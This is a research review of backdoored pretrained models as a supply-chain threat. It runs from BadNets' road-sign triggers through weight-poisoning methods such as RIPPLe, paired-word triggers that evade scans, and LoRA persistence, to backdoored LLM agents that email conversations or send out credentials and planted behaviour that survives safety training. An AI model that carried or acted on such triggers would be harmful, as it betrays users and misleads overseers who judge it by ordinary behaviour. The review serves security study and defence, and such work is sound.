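# Research on backdoored pretrained models as a supply-chain threat

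## How BadNets made the downloaded model a security problem

A backdoored model is a machine-learning model that behaves normally on almost every input but misbehaves when the input contains a trigger, a property the attacker chose in advance, such as a sticker on a road sign or a rare word in a sentence. The danger comes mostly from how people get their models. Few people who use machine learning train their own models from scratch. They start from a model someone else has trained, and they cannot tell by inspecting it what it will do in every case. Research on backdoors as a supply-chain threat largely goes back to *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg of New York University. They built backdoored models, tested whether one stayed harmful after a user had adapted it, and examined how easily an attacker could have passed one to the public unnoticed.

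### Weights, fine-tuning and model hubs

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by some of these weights, adds others, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. In a classifier, the last layer produces a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the correct answers, and the weights then stay fixed. Two networks with the same layout can run on the same code and behave quite differently because their weights differ.

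Training a model from scratch is expensive. In 2017 a good image classifier could take weeks to train on many graphics processors, and Gu and colleagues mention that two days before that year's deadline for the field's largest conference, the rental price of one 16-processor Amazon machine hit its ceiling of $144 an hour. A user who can't afford this can pay a cloud company to do the training, or download a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for her own task. This second option is called transfer learning. It works because much of what an image network learns, such as how to detect edges, is useful for almost any picture, and it can cut training to a few hours on a single processor. Language models are now reused in the same way on a larger scale. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a small number of models, pretrained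 on vast amounts of data, that support a wide range of applications built by other organisations.

People exchange these models on model hubs, the largest of which is now Hugging Face. Each model there sits in a version-controlled folder that can hold any files its publisher likes (Hugging Face, *Hub documentation*). Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. Düzgün (2026) reported 3,273,389 public model repositories by November 2026 in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

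### Two different dangers in one download

A model file can contain a program. Many models built with PyTorch, a common software library, come as "pickle" files, which are sequences of instructions that the computer carries out to rebuild the stored data. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows how an attacker can add an instruction with a few lines of code. When the victim loads the file, the data load intact and the attacker's command also runs. This is ordinary malware that targets the user's computer, so the quality of the model hardly matters. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case from November 2026 in which a supposed language model ran code to steal credentials before the computer had read any weights, and a second upload from the same account contained no weights.

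A backdoor in the weights involves no code. The attacker trains the model to learn what Microsoft calls "a conditional instruction", and the user downloads a table of numbers like any other. Loading the file is harmless, but the model gives harmful answers when somebody presents the trigger. File formats that store only numbers block malicious programs but don't prevent this kind of backdoor. Virus scanners also miss it because they look for suspicious code, and the file contains none. NIST accordingly treats scanning model files as useful against some supply-chain risks, but holds that finding a poisoned model takes new methods.

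### What the attacker has to achieve

Gu and colleagues describe two parties, a user who wants a model and a trainer who supplies it. In outsourced training, the user sends the trainer the layout of the network and the training data, and receives weights. Because she does not fully trust the trainer, she measures the model's accuracy on a validation set of labelled examples she kept back, and accepts the model only if it reaches a threshold *a*. She may base that threshold on her knowledge of the task, a simpler model she trained herself, or a contract.

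The attacker can instead upload a backdoored model to a public repository, from which the user downloads it. The user may test the model on the public validation data that come with it. She then fine-tunes it for a related task on data the attacker never sees.

Two conditions define success for the attacker:

- The model's accuracy on the user's validation data is at least *a*, because otherwise she rejects it.
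- For every input *x* that carries the trigger, the backdoored model gives a different output from the one an honestly trained model would have given.

For an attack through a downloaded model to succeed, the model must still be accurate on ordinary inputs and give wrong outputs on inputs containing the attacker's trigger after the user has trained it for her new task. The expanded 2019 version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, adds that the model must also do well on its original task, since the user may test it before adapting it.

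The second condition covers both targeted and untargeted attacks. A targeted attack fixes the wrong answer in advance, so that the model classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, for example. An untargeted attack only has to make the model wrong. This difference matters a good deal for transfer learning.

The attacker has wide control over training and can add examples with false labels, change the learning rate, or set weights by hand. He cannot change the architecture, because the user specified it and would notice. This rules out the easy design, in which a second network detects the trigger and overrides the normal network's output. A single network with a fixed architecture must both handle ordinary inputs correctly and respond to the trigger, using only its weights, and it was not obvious beforehand that an off-the-shelf network had the capacity for this.

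Validation cannot expose such a backdoor because it measures accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the attacker leaves that accuracy intact. It would work only if the validation set contained the trigger, and the attacker picks a trigger that the set does not contain. A larger validation set from the same source doesn't help. The user also can't test for the trigger directly, because it could be any pattern that a network can learn to recognise, and only the attacker knows which. Gu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack on models that many users train jointly. In that attack, poisoning 10% of the training data made the model misclassify one class 99% of the time, an error that any validation set would reveal.

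Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that make an untampered model fail. An attacker who wants to make an untampered sign detector fail must search for a sticker pattern that happens to work on it. The publisher of a backdoored detector chooses the sticker first and trains the model to respond to it, so the sticker can look ordinary.

### Digits, then stop signs

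The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. BadNets calls this a toy problem, but it shows the mechanism clearly. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or, in a variant, a small pattern of pixels there. The researchers checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor by accident. They then copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them the labels they wanted the model to learn, and retrained a standard network on the originals and copies together. In some runs they also had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn both to read clean digits and to respond to the trigger.

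In the most ambitious version of the attack, the trigger shifted every label by one, so that a 3 became a 4 and a 4 became a 5. The backdoored network's error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the honestly trained network's average of 0.50%. On triggered images, where an answer counted as correct if it matched the attacker's label, the error was 0.56%, so the attack worked more than 99% of the time. A simpler version, which turned one chosen digit into another, succeeded for all 90 possible pairs, with an error of at most 0.09% on triggered images.

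Poisoned copies making up 10% of the training set were enough to implant the backdoor. A larger share made the backdoor more reliable but the model slightly worse on clean images. BadNets also reports that some filters in the network's first layer did nothing except detect the trigger.

BadNets also tested a harder and more realistic case, road signs. It used Faster R-CNN, at the time a leading system for finding and classifying objects in photographs, trained on 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. They were pasted onto the training images digitally, scaled to the sign but not corrected for its angle.

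With the yellow square as the trigger, the backdoored model classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The rate was 93.7% with the flower and 94.2% with the bomb. Average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 90.2% and 87.1% respectively, against 90.0% for the model without a backdoor, so a user who checked only the average would have seen little sign of a problem. But in the model with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who had a model without a backdoor for comparison might well have questioned that drop, but few users have one.

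BadNets also reports a test on a real stop sign. The researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a sign near their office, photographed it, and gave the photograph to the model, which labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph of one sign can't establish a success rate, but it shows that a backdoor trained on squares pasted into images can respond to a real piece of paper.

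Another version of the attack trained the model to give a random incorrect label to any sign with the trigger, a yellow square. Accuracy on those signs dropped to 1.3%, compared with 82.0% for a model without the backdoor. Accuracy on clean signs was 86.4%, a loss of 3.6 points, which BadNets calls marginal. BadNets also identifies three groups of neurons in the backdoored network that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. They were in the last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that pick out visual features, and they made the next experiment possible.

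### What survived retraining on Swedish signs

The results so far concern a user who runs the model as delivered. BadNets also tested the other half of its threat model by simulating a user who downloads the US sign detector and retrains it to detect Swedish signs, using only clean Swedish data. As was common at the time, the user froze the convolutional layers and retrained the three fully connected layers from scratch. These layers turn features into labels, and the last one had to be enlarged because the Swedish data have five classes and the US data three.

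The resulting model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly above the 72.7% of a model derived from a US detector without a backdoor. On signs with the trigger sticker, it scored 61.6%, while the backdoor-free model scored 70.2%. The backdoor therefore lowered accuracy by 8.6 points beyond the effect of the sticker covering part of the sign. For some classes, the sticker itself caused much of the drop. It lowered the backdoor-free model's accuracy on warning signs from 68.1% to 50.8%.

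That is some way below the 25% drop that Gu and colleagues report in their abstract, which comes from a strengthened version of the attack. In that version, the attacker multiplies the weights leading into the trigger-detecting neurons by a factor *k* before publishing the US model, so that these neurons activate more strongly and disrupt any layers the user later adds on top.

| Swedish model | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
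|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored, not strengthened | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, *k* = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored, *k* = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, *k* = 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% |
| Backdoored, *k* = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The 25% fits the row for *k* = 20, where triggered accuracy is 45.1%, compared with 70.2% for the honest model. Gu and colleagues report an accompanying 3% drop in clean accuracy, but the drop appears larger in their own results, where clean accuracy is 68.3%, 4.4 points below the honest model and 6.6 below the unstrengthened backdoored one. This loss makes the attacker's first condition harder to meet. A user who knew what an honest model would score on Swedish signs, and set her threshold there, would reject this model. In practice she probably would not know, since she downloaded a model to avoid training one.

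Two features of the experiment limit what it proves. First, the user retrained only the last layers, so the experiment's design left the trigger-detecting neurons unchanged. Second, the attacker could make the Swedish model less accurate when a yellow square was present, but could not choose which wrong label it gave, because the user had discarded the layers that connected the trigger to a label.

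Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) argued this second point strongly in *Regula Sub-rosa*. They wrote that transfer learning "completely" disrupts a conventional backdoor, because the trigger is tied to the final classification layer, which the user replaces. This seems right about the chosen label but too strong otherwise, since the neurons in the Swedish model still fired and did damage. They instead tied the trigger to the internal features of a class the user had not yet added, in layers they expected the user to leave frozen. When the user added that class, the trigger again produced the attacker's chosen label. Retraining more of the layers disrupted even this version, though it could reduce accuracy, which left open whether any backdoor could survive fine-tuning of all the weights.

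### The Caffe Model Zoo

Because a backdoored model does no harm until somebody downloads it, the last part of the 2017 study examined the most popular source of pretrained models at the time, the Caffe Model Zoo. This collection for the Caffe deep-learning software held 39 models, most of them for image recognition. The models spread well beyond Caffe because scripts could convert them for TensorFlow, Keras, Apple's CoreML and several other frameworks.

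The Zoo relied on trust. BAIR, the Berkeley group behind Caffe, listed community models on a wiki page that anyone could edit. Each entry normally led to a short description on GitHub, with a link to the weights. Contributors chose where to host the weights, and BAIR noted that Dropbox worked fine. The description was also supposed to include a SHA1 hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that users could recompute it after downloading and check that the two matched. BAIR supplied a script to automate this check.

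An attacker could edit the wiki, either to add a backdoored model or to point an existing entry to one. The attacker could also break into the server that held the weights, or swap the file in transit if the connection was unencrypted. A published hash helps against a swapped file but not against an edited wiki entry, because the attacker can publish the backdoored model's hash there.

Even the protection that hashes give was often missing. Gu and colleagues found 22 entries with no hash. One popular model, Network in Network, had a hash that did not match the file, and although it had 49 stars and 24 comments, no commenter had mentioned the mismatch. The cause was probably innocent. Gu and colleagues suspect that the contributor updated the weights and forgot to update the hash, and they did not report finding a backdoored model anywhere in the Zoo. They concluded that users would be unlikely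 to notice if someone did tamper with a model.

Gu, Liu and colleagues counted again for the 2019 version and found no improvement. There were now 44 models, and 20 of the 27 with GitHub descriptions lacked a hash. BAIR's script failed on 22 of those 27, so they concluded that most people were probably downloading models by hand and skipping the check. They also examined Keras, another popular framework, which downloaded weights automatically and appeared to verify them, but because of a bug it never did. When they replaced the listed hash with zeros, Keras still downloaded and loaded the model. They reported the bug to the developers.

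Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg recommended in 2017 that users get pretrained models from trusted sources over channels that protect the file in transit, and that repositories require digital signatures. They also called for research into detecting backdoors in a model's weights, which they expected to be difficult. As a starting point, they suggested looking for parts of the network that never activate during validation and finding out what they do.

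## Weight poisoning that survives fine-tuning

In the road-sign experiment of Gu and colleagues, the user retrained only the last layers. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) note in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* that fine-tuning in language processing usually retrains every weight. The user's examples don't contain the trigger, so her training does nothing to maintain the planted behaviour. Networks also tend to lose some of what they learned before when they learn a new task, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The attacker can't choose the user's data or training settings.

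Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, asked whether an attacker could prepare weights so that a backdoor survives fine-tuning. They worked mainly with BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, in a version with about 110 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. They fine-tuned it only to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email.

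### Two nested optimisations

Training a network means reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Two losses matter here. The user's fine-tuning loss, L_FT, is low when the model does her task well. The attacker's poisoning loss, L_P, is low when the model gives his chosen label to texts containing the trigger. If he publishes weights θ, she turns them into new weights FT(θ) by reducing L_FT, and the backdoor has to work in those new weights. He is therefore looking for weights θ_P such that

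θ_P = arg min L_P(FT(θ)), where FT(θ) ≈ arg min L_FT(θ)

Here "arg min" means the weights that make the loss as small as possible. The user's minimisation is nested inside the attacker's, so evaluating a single candidate θ exactly would take a full fine-tuning run, and ordinary gradient descent can't solve the problem directly. As in BadNets, the model must also perform the user's task well.

Kurita and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the victim's learning rate or her optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. They test two levels of knowledge about her data. With "full data knowledge", he has the dataset she will use, which is plausible if it is public. With "domain shift", he has only a dataset for a similar task, such as long IMDb film reviews when hers are short extracts from reviews.

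### What one fine-tuning step does to the backdoor

An attacker who follows BadNets trains a model on poisoned examples and publishes it without accounting for the user's later fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues' method, RIPPLe (Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning), accounts for the first step of that fine-tuning when poisoning the weights.

The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. In one fine-tuning step the user moves the weights a short way against the gradient of her own loss, from θ to θ − η∇L_FT, where η is the learning rate. To estimate what a small movement does to any loss, one multiplies each entry of that loss's gradient by the change in the corresponding weight and adds up the results. For the poisoning loss this gives

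L_P(θ − η∇L_FT) − L_P(θ) ≈ −η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

where the dot is the inner product, the same multiply-and-add operation applied to the two gradients. If it is positive, the user's step lowers the attacker's loss too, and her training strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, her step weakens the backdoor. RIPPLe penalises the negative case by minimising

L_P + λ · max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

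In a model with two weights, a poisoning gradient of (1, 0) and a fine-tuning gradient of (−0.5, 0.2) have an inner product of 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.2 = −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the user's fine-tuning step raises the poisoning loss by about 0.05, and RIPPLe adds a penalty of 0.5λ. If the fine-tuning gradient were (0.5, 0.2) instead, the step would lower the poisoning loss by about 0.05 and the penalty would be zero.

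In the domain-shift case, the attacker roughly approximates the fine-tuning gradient by computing it on a substitute dataset. The formula that uses this gradient is also an approximation. It covers a single small step from the published weights and drops terms that grow with the square of the learning rate, while real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps and the gradients change along the way. The derivation therefore doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will last, so the evidence for RIPPLe is experimental.

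### Why rare trigger words help

BERT first looks up each word, or piece of a word, in a table that assigns it a list of numbers called its embedding. Fine-tuning usually changes the embedding of a word very little if the word hardly occurs in the user's data. Kurita and colleagues therefore chose rare triggers, namely "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". A common word such as "the" would also set off the backdoor by accident so often that the user would notice.

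Before running RIPPLe, the attacker can also replace the triggers' embeddings, a step called embedding surgery. The attacker uses a simple classifier to pick ten words strongly associated with the chosen label, favoring frequent words because they are more likely to mean the same thing in another dataset. The attacker then averages those words' embeddings in a cleanly fine-tuned model and assigns the average to the triggers. For positive sentiment, the words picked from the IMDb data included "great", "excellent" and "wonderful", along with the number 7, presumably from ratings out of ten. A trigger such as "cf" is therefore already associated with positive sentiment when RIPPLe begins, which leaves less for the training to change.

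In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) put the whole backdoor in a single word's embedding and left the rest of BERT unchanged. They used only IMDb data, and the trigger still worked on 100% of the texts after the model was fine-tuned on the short reviews.

Rarity may not be why these triggers survive fine-tuning, though. Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor that ties the trigger to a fixed internal output of the pretrained model instead of a label, so the attacker needn't know the user's task. They counted how many copies of a trigger it took to change the fine-tuned model's answer. "The", which occurred 40,124 times in the fine-tuning data, needed 1.72 copies on average, while "useful", with 128 occurrences, needed 3.46. Words that matter for judging sentiment needed many more, with 8.40 copies for "great" and 14.8 for "bad". Shen and colleagues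 suspect that fine-tuning changes what the model has learned about words that matter to the task and leaves other words mostly alone. "Cf" is both rare and irrelevant to the task, so the success of such triggers fits either explanation.

### Sentiment, toxicity and spam

Kurita and colleagues tested the attack on sentiment in short film reviews, toxicity in posts and spam in the Enron email collection. The attacker's target labels were "positive", "not toxic" and "not spam". The researchers inserted one trigger word into each review, three into each post and 30 into each email, roughly in proportion to text length. They measured success by the label flip rate, which is the share of texts from the other class that the model assigns to the target class when they contain the trigger. A model without a backdoor also scores slightly above zero because it misclassifies some texts.

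Each cell below gives the label flip rate, followed by performance on clean texts in brackets. Performance is measured as accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for the other two tasks. Macro F1 is a score out of 100 that gives both classes equal weight.

| Task and attacker's data | Honest model | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLe with embedding surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, IMDb only | 4.2% (92.9) | 14.5% (83.1) | 99.8% (92.7) | 100% (92.2) |
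| Toxicity, user's dataset | 7.3% (80.2) | 99.2% (78.3) | 100% (79.3) | 100% (79.3) |
| Toxicity, Jigsaw comments only | 7.3% (80.2) | 74.2% (81.2) | 80.4% (79.4) | 96.7% (80.7) |
| Toxicity, Twitter posts only | 7.3% (80.2) | 79.5% (77.3) | 87.1% (79.7) | 100% (80.9) |
| Spam, user's dataset | 0.4% (99.0) | 97.1% (41.0) | 0.4% (98.8) | 57.8% (98.8) |
| Spam, Lingspam emails only | 0.4% (99.0) | 97.3% (41.0) | 24.5% (68.1) | 60.5% (68.8) |

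The most striking result, on sentiment, makes the penalty look more effective than it is. When the attacker had Yelp or Amazon reviews instead of IMDb ones, plain poisoning also flipped 100% of labels. Yang and colleagues repeated the IMDb case with somewhat different training choices and got 94.16% for plain poisoning, against 99.53% for RIPPLe with embedding surgery. In the original sentiment tests, RIPPLe's more dependable benefit was doing less damage to clean accuracy. On toxicity, flip rates did improve in the tests where the attacker lacked the user's data, and much of that gain came from embedding surgery.

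The attacks worked least well on spam detection. Plain poisoning flipped nearly every label but ruined the classifier, and a model that called almost every email legitimate would produce much the same numbers with no working trigger. With the user's dataset, RIPPLe alone kept the classifier intact but planted no backdoor. With only Lingspam emails, it flipped 24.5% of labels and seriously damaged the classifier. The only setup that flipped a majority of labels (57.8%) with almost no loss of clean performance combined RIPPLe with embedding surgery and used the user's dataset. Kurita and colleagues attribute the weak results to spam's obvious signals, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes, which a few trigger words can't easily outweigh.

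They also tested ordinary words as triggers, using the names of five companies (Airbnb, Salesforce, Atlassian, Splunk and Nvidia) to trigger positive sentiment. When the attacker had access to the user's dataset, the attack flipped 100% of labels, and the model had 92% accuracy on clean data. This version of the attack seems more worrying to me because nobody has to insert an unusual word. Anyone who names the company in a bad review triggers the backdoor.

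### Aggressive fine-tuning and a vocabulary scan

The main tests used a learning rate of 0.00002 and updated the weights after every 32 examples. When Kurita and colleagues raised the rate to 0.00005 and cut the batch to eight examples, the best method's flip rate on sentiment, with full data knowledge, fell from 100% to 63.1%. The higher learning rate caused most of the drop, since raising it alone gave 65.0%, while the smaller batch alone gave 99.7%. Preparing the poisoned weights with the same higher rate didn't help the attacker. XLNet, another language model of the period, lost more of its backdoor under the harsher settings, with a flip rate of 40.2%.

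Kurita and colleagues suggest that users could defend themselves by fine-tuning at a learning rate close to the highest at which training still works. However, this also lowered the unpoisoned sentiment model's accuracy from 92.9% to 90.9%. The defense is also unreliable, since the flip rate on toxicity detection stayed at 100% when the attacker had full knowledge of the fine-tuning data.

Kurita and colleagues' other defence is to search for the trigger itself. They inserted every word in the vocabulary into a sample of texts, one word at a time, and plotted how often the label flipped against how common the word is in a large collection of books. The triggers stood well apart from other rare words in the sentiment and toxicity models, but were harder to pick out in the spam model because they flipped fewer labels. Yang and colleagues recommend much the same check. It depends on the trigger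 being a single word, and Kurita and colleagues expected attackers to move on to triggers made of several words.

### Poisoning the early layers

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, set out to defeat both defences. Ordinary poisoning computes its loss from the output of the last layer, so the backdoor ends up mostly in the upper layers, which fine-tuning changes most. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, also found that fine-tuning mainly affects BERT's top layers, although teaching it to analyse grammar altered most of the model. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) confirms the general pattern and adds that the lower layers also change slightly.

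Li and colleagues attached the same small classifier to the output of every layer and trained on the sum of the losses, which forced even the earliest layers to respond to the trigger. After fine-tuning on clean data, the early layers still responded, and the response faded only in layers near the top.

Li and colleagues tested layerwise poisoning at a learning rate of 0.0001, twice the top of the range they give as normal for BERT. On short film reviews with full data knowledge, it flipped 56.5% of labels, against 18.0% for RIPPLe, 12.0% for plain poisoning and 8.9% for an unpoisoned model. With only IMDb data it flipped 51.0%, against 16.0% for RIPPLe. But they ran RIPPLe without embedding surgery, so they didn't compare their method with the strongest earlier one. Clean accuracy in the full-knowledge case was 89.5%, three points below the unpoisoned model. The attack was also weak on long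 texts. On IMDb reviews, when the attacker had only the short reviews to train on, one trigger flipped 15.0% of labels and ten flipped 55.7%.

The attack used pairs of words as triggers to evade the vocabulary scan. The model learned to give the attacker's label when "cf" and "bb" both appeared, and the correct label when only one did, so testing words singly finds nothing. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so a scan for pairs would have to test about 450 million. On short reviews, pairs worked slightly less well than single triggers, at 54.5% with full data knowledge. On the Enron emails they worked better, flipping 72.4% against 48.4% for single triggers, perhaps because a learned link between two words is harder to erase.

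### More data, larger models and cheaper fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on more data can also weaken a backdoor. Shen and colleagues found that most of their triggers held up well until the fine-tuning set reached about 128,000 examples, and that 512,000 neutralised the attack. Extra passes over the same examples had much less effect. Most of the classification datasets they looked at on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples, so few users would have fine-tuned on enough data to be safe.

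Many users no longer retrain every weight. LoRA, now a standard way to fine-tune large models with less computation, freezes the published weights and trains a small correction to add to them, which returns the attacker to roughly the position he had in BadNets. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference using simpler poisoning methods than RIPPLe. In BERT, a rare-word backdoor planted with IMDb data worked on 77.63% of triggered reviews after full fine-tuning and 99.70% after LoRA. In LLaMA, a much larger model from Meta, the success rate of a backdoor triggered by a whole sentence fell to 14.19% after full fine-tuning but stayed at 100% after LoRA. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) attributes the backdoor's survival to the correction, which is too weak relative to the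 frozen weights and whose direction does too little to favour the correct answer over the attacker's.

Even in the LLaMA test, the model only chose between two labels. The main results of Kurita and Li come from small classifiers from 2020 and 2021, and their percentages can't be applied to a model that writes text and may be fine-tuned several times by its users for different purposes. However, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of aligning the two gradients to the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 families of language models, where earlier methods lost 50 to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning.

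## Backdoors in large language models and the effect of later training

At worst, the classifiers that Kurita and colleagues poisoned in 2020 could return a wrong label. The language models people download today write text and code, and many run as agents. In an agent, software gives the model a task, runs the commands the model writes, and feeds back the results until the task is done. An attacker who plants a backdoor in such a model can therefore choose an action for it to carry out on the user's machine.

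### From a wrong label to an action

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, built an example backdoor for agents that repair software. The trigger was a short comment in a code file. When the agent read the comment, the model wrote a command that would send the user's stored credentials to the attacker. The attacker can activate the backdoor by getting the comment into something the agent will read, without prompting the model directly.

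A backdoor that changes an agent's actions can also be harder to notice than one that makes its answers wrong. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes agent backdoors that change only an intermediate step, such as which outside service the agent calls. The final answer is still correct, so a user who checks only the answer would find nothing wrong.

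*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger instead of a piece of text, so an innocent user could set off the backdoor just by having a long conversation. In one test, the backdoored model was supposed to email the conversation to the attacker. It wrote the email command with the right contents in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of those over 700. The last figure comes from only 32 conversations, and Wen and colleagues call the test a proof of concept, since some software would ask the user before sending anything.

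### Why safety training may not clean a model

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024) found that planted behaviour persisted through several standard safety training methods, as Microsoft reported in 2026.

Further training may not remove a backdoor from a downloaded model. The user's examples don't contain the trigger, so they correct only what the model does without it. Afterwards the model may refuse every harmful request she tries and still behave as the attacker intended when the trigger appears. Good behaviour after safety training is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Later studies have found results ranging from almost complete removal to none.

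### How much of a backdoor remains

Cui and colleagues planted a backdoor in three small language models that made them refuse to answer when the trigger was present. They then simulated a suspicious user by fine-tuning the models on clean examples of the task the attacker had targeted, which was judging the sentiment of film reviews. Zhan and colleagues simulated a developer who turns a downloaded model into a coding agent, and trained each model for 3,000 updates on clean examples of software repair. Both groups compared an ordinary backdoor with one they had hardened against later training.

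| Model | Ordinary backdoor at release | Ordinary, after clean training | Hardened, after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights (Cui and colleagues) | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2, 1 billion | 87% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion (Zhan and colleagues) | 100% | 8% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 74% |
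| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 37% |

Clean training removed most of the ordinary backdoor in five of the six models. In one of those five, its success rate fell to 0%, but it had worked on fewer than half of the triggered inputs before the training. Cui and colleagues then trained their models on mathematics and programming. Afterward, the ordinary backdoor kept less than 30% of its original success rate in every model, while the hardened backdoor still worked on 99 to 100% of triggered inputs.

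That second round included some clean sentiment examples, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task. The examples seem to have helped preserve the backdoor too, so users who take this precaution may help an attacker. Without them, the hardened backdoor in the 1.5-billion-weight model fell to 67%, and the model's sentiment accuracy fell from 88% to 81%.

After the 3,000 updates, Zhan and colleagues also trained their agents with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for solving software problems. This hardly changed the backdoors' remaining success rates. The ordinary backdoor ended at 7%, 20% and 8% in the three models, and the hardened one at 22%, 76% and 36%. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so a change of one or two points means little. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, success in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%.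 Zhan and colleagues leave open why such increases occur. Even a 7% success rate is serious for an agent, because it may encounter the trigger many times and a single leak is enough to expose the credentials.

Cui and colleagues explain which backdoors survive the clean updates by whether the attacker's and the user's gradients agree, which is also the basis of RIPPLe. The two gradients conflicted in all three models with an ordinary backdoor and agreed slightly in the hardened ones. How firmly the model had learned the backdoor before release also mattered. Among variants with similar gradient agreement, the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. But high success at release does not ensure that a backdoor survives. A trigger chosen only to work well at the start worked on every triggered input in all three models, but after the clean updates it worked on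 91%, 4% and 77%.

Both backdoors made the largest coding model much worse at software repair, which is a weakness in a real attack. The original model solved 33.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a standard test of software repair. It solved 6.7% with the ordinary backdoor and 5.3% with the hardened one. A user who knew the original score would probably reject either backdoored model. The two smaller models solved none of the problems even before they were backdoored, so this test can't measure whether the attack did similar damage to them.

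In other tests, backdoors partly survived later training. Wen and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions, then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news stories by topic. The attack's success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted the stories with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so a user would not have noticed the backdoor from the model's accuracy on this task.

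The survey also reports tests by Cao and colleagues of whether repeating the safety training, a step called realignment, removes backdoors from two older models, Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Backdoors with short triggers were nearly ineffective after one round, while those triggered by whole sentences kept a high success rate after several rounds. Long triggers may be easier to spot in use, however. The survey describes another backdoor in agents for web navigation and similar tasks that hardly weakened when the defender retrained the model on clean data.

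These studies differ in trigger, model and training, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. Comparisons within a single study are more useful. Cui and colleagues kept the model and the clean-up fixed, and moved the result from 0% to 100% by changing the trigger and how they chose it. Zhan and colleagues kept the trigger and changed how they prepared the model, which moved the result from 20% to 74%. Updates on worked examples eroded the backdoor, while reinforcement learning mostly did not. More of the same training helped somewhat but did not eliminate the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model, and there was no clear pattern by model size.

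Further training is therefore likely to weaken a carelessly made backdoor, but it may do little against one whose maker expected further training. Users can't easily tell which kind of backdoor their model has.

### How an honest publisher can ship a backdoor

In the attacks described so far, the attacker was the publisher or someone who tampered with the publisher's model. But a language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. An attacker who gets documents into that collection could plant a backdoor without access to the model, and the publisher would release the model unaware of it. The digital signatures that Gu and colleagues recommended would not help, because the file would be the one the publisher made.

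Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested this by training models of up to 7 billion weights from scratch, with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to be helpful and safe. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect. One trigger made the models produce gibberish for up to 100% of prompts, and another made them repeat private text from their instructions. The third attack biased the models' factual answers and product recommendations for all users. It was not strictly a backdoor because it had no trigger.

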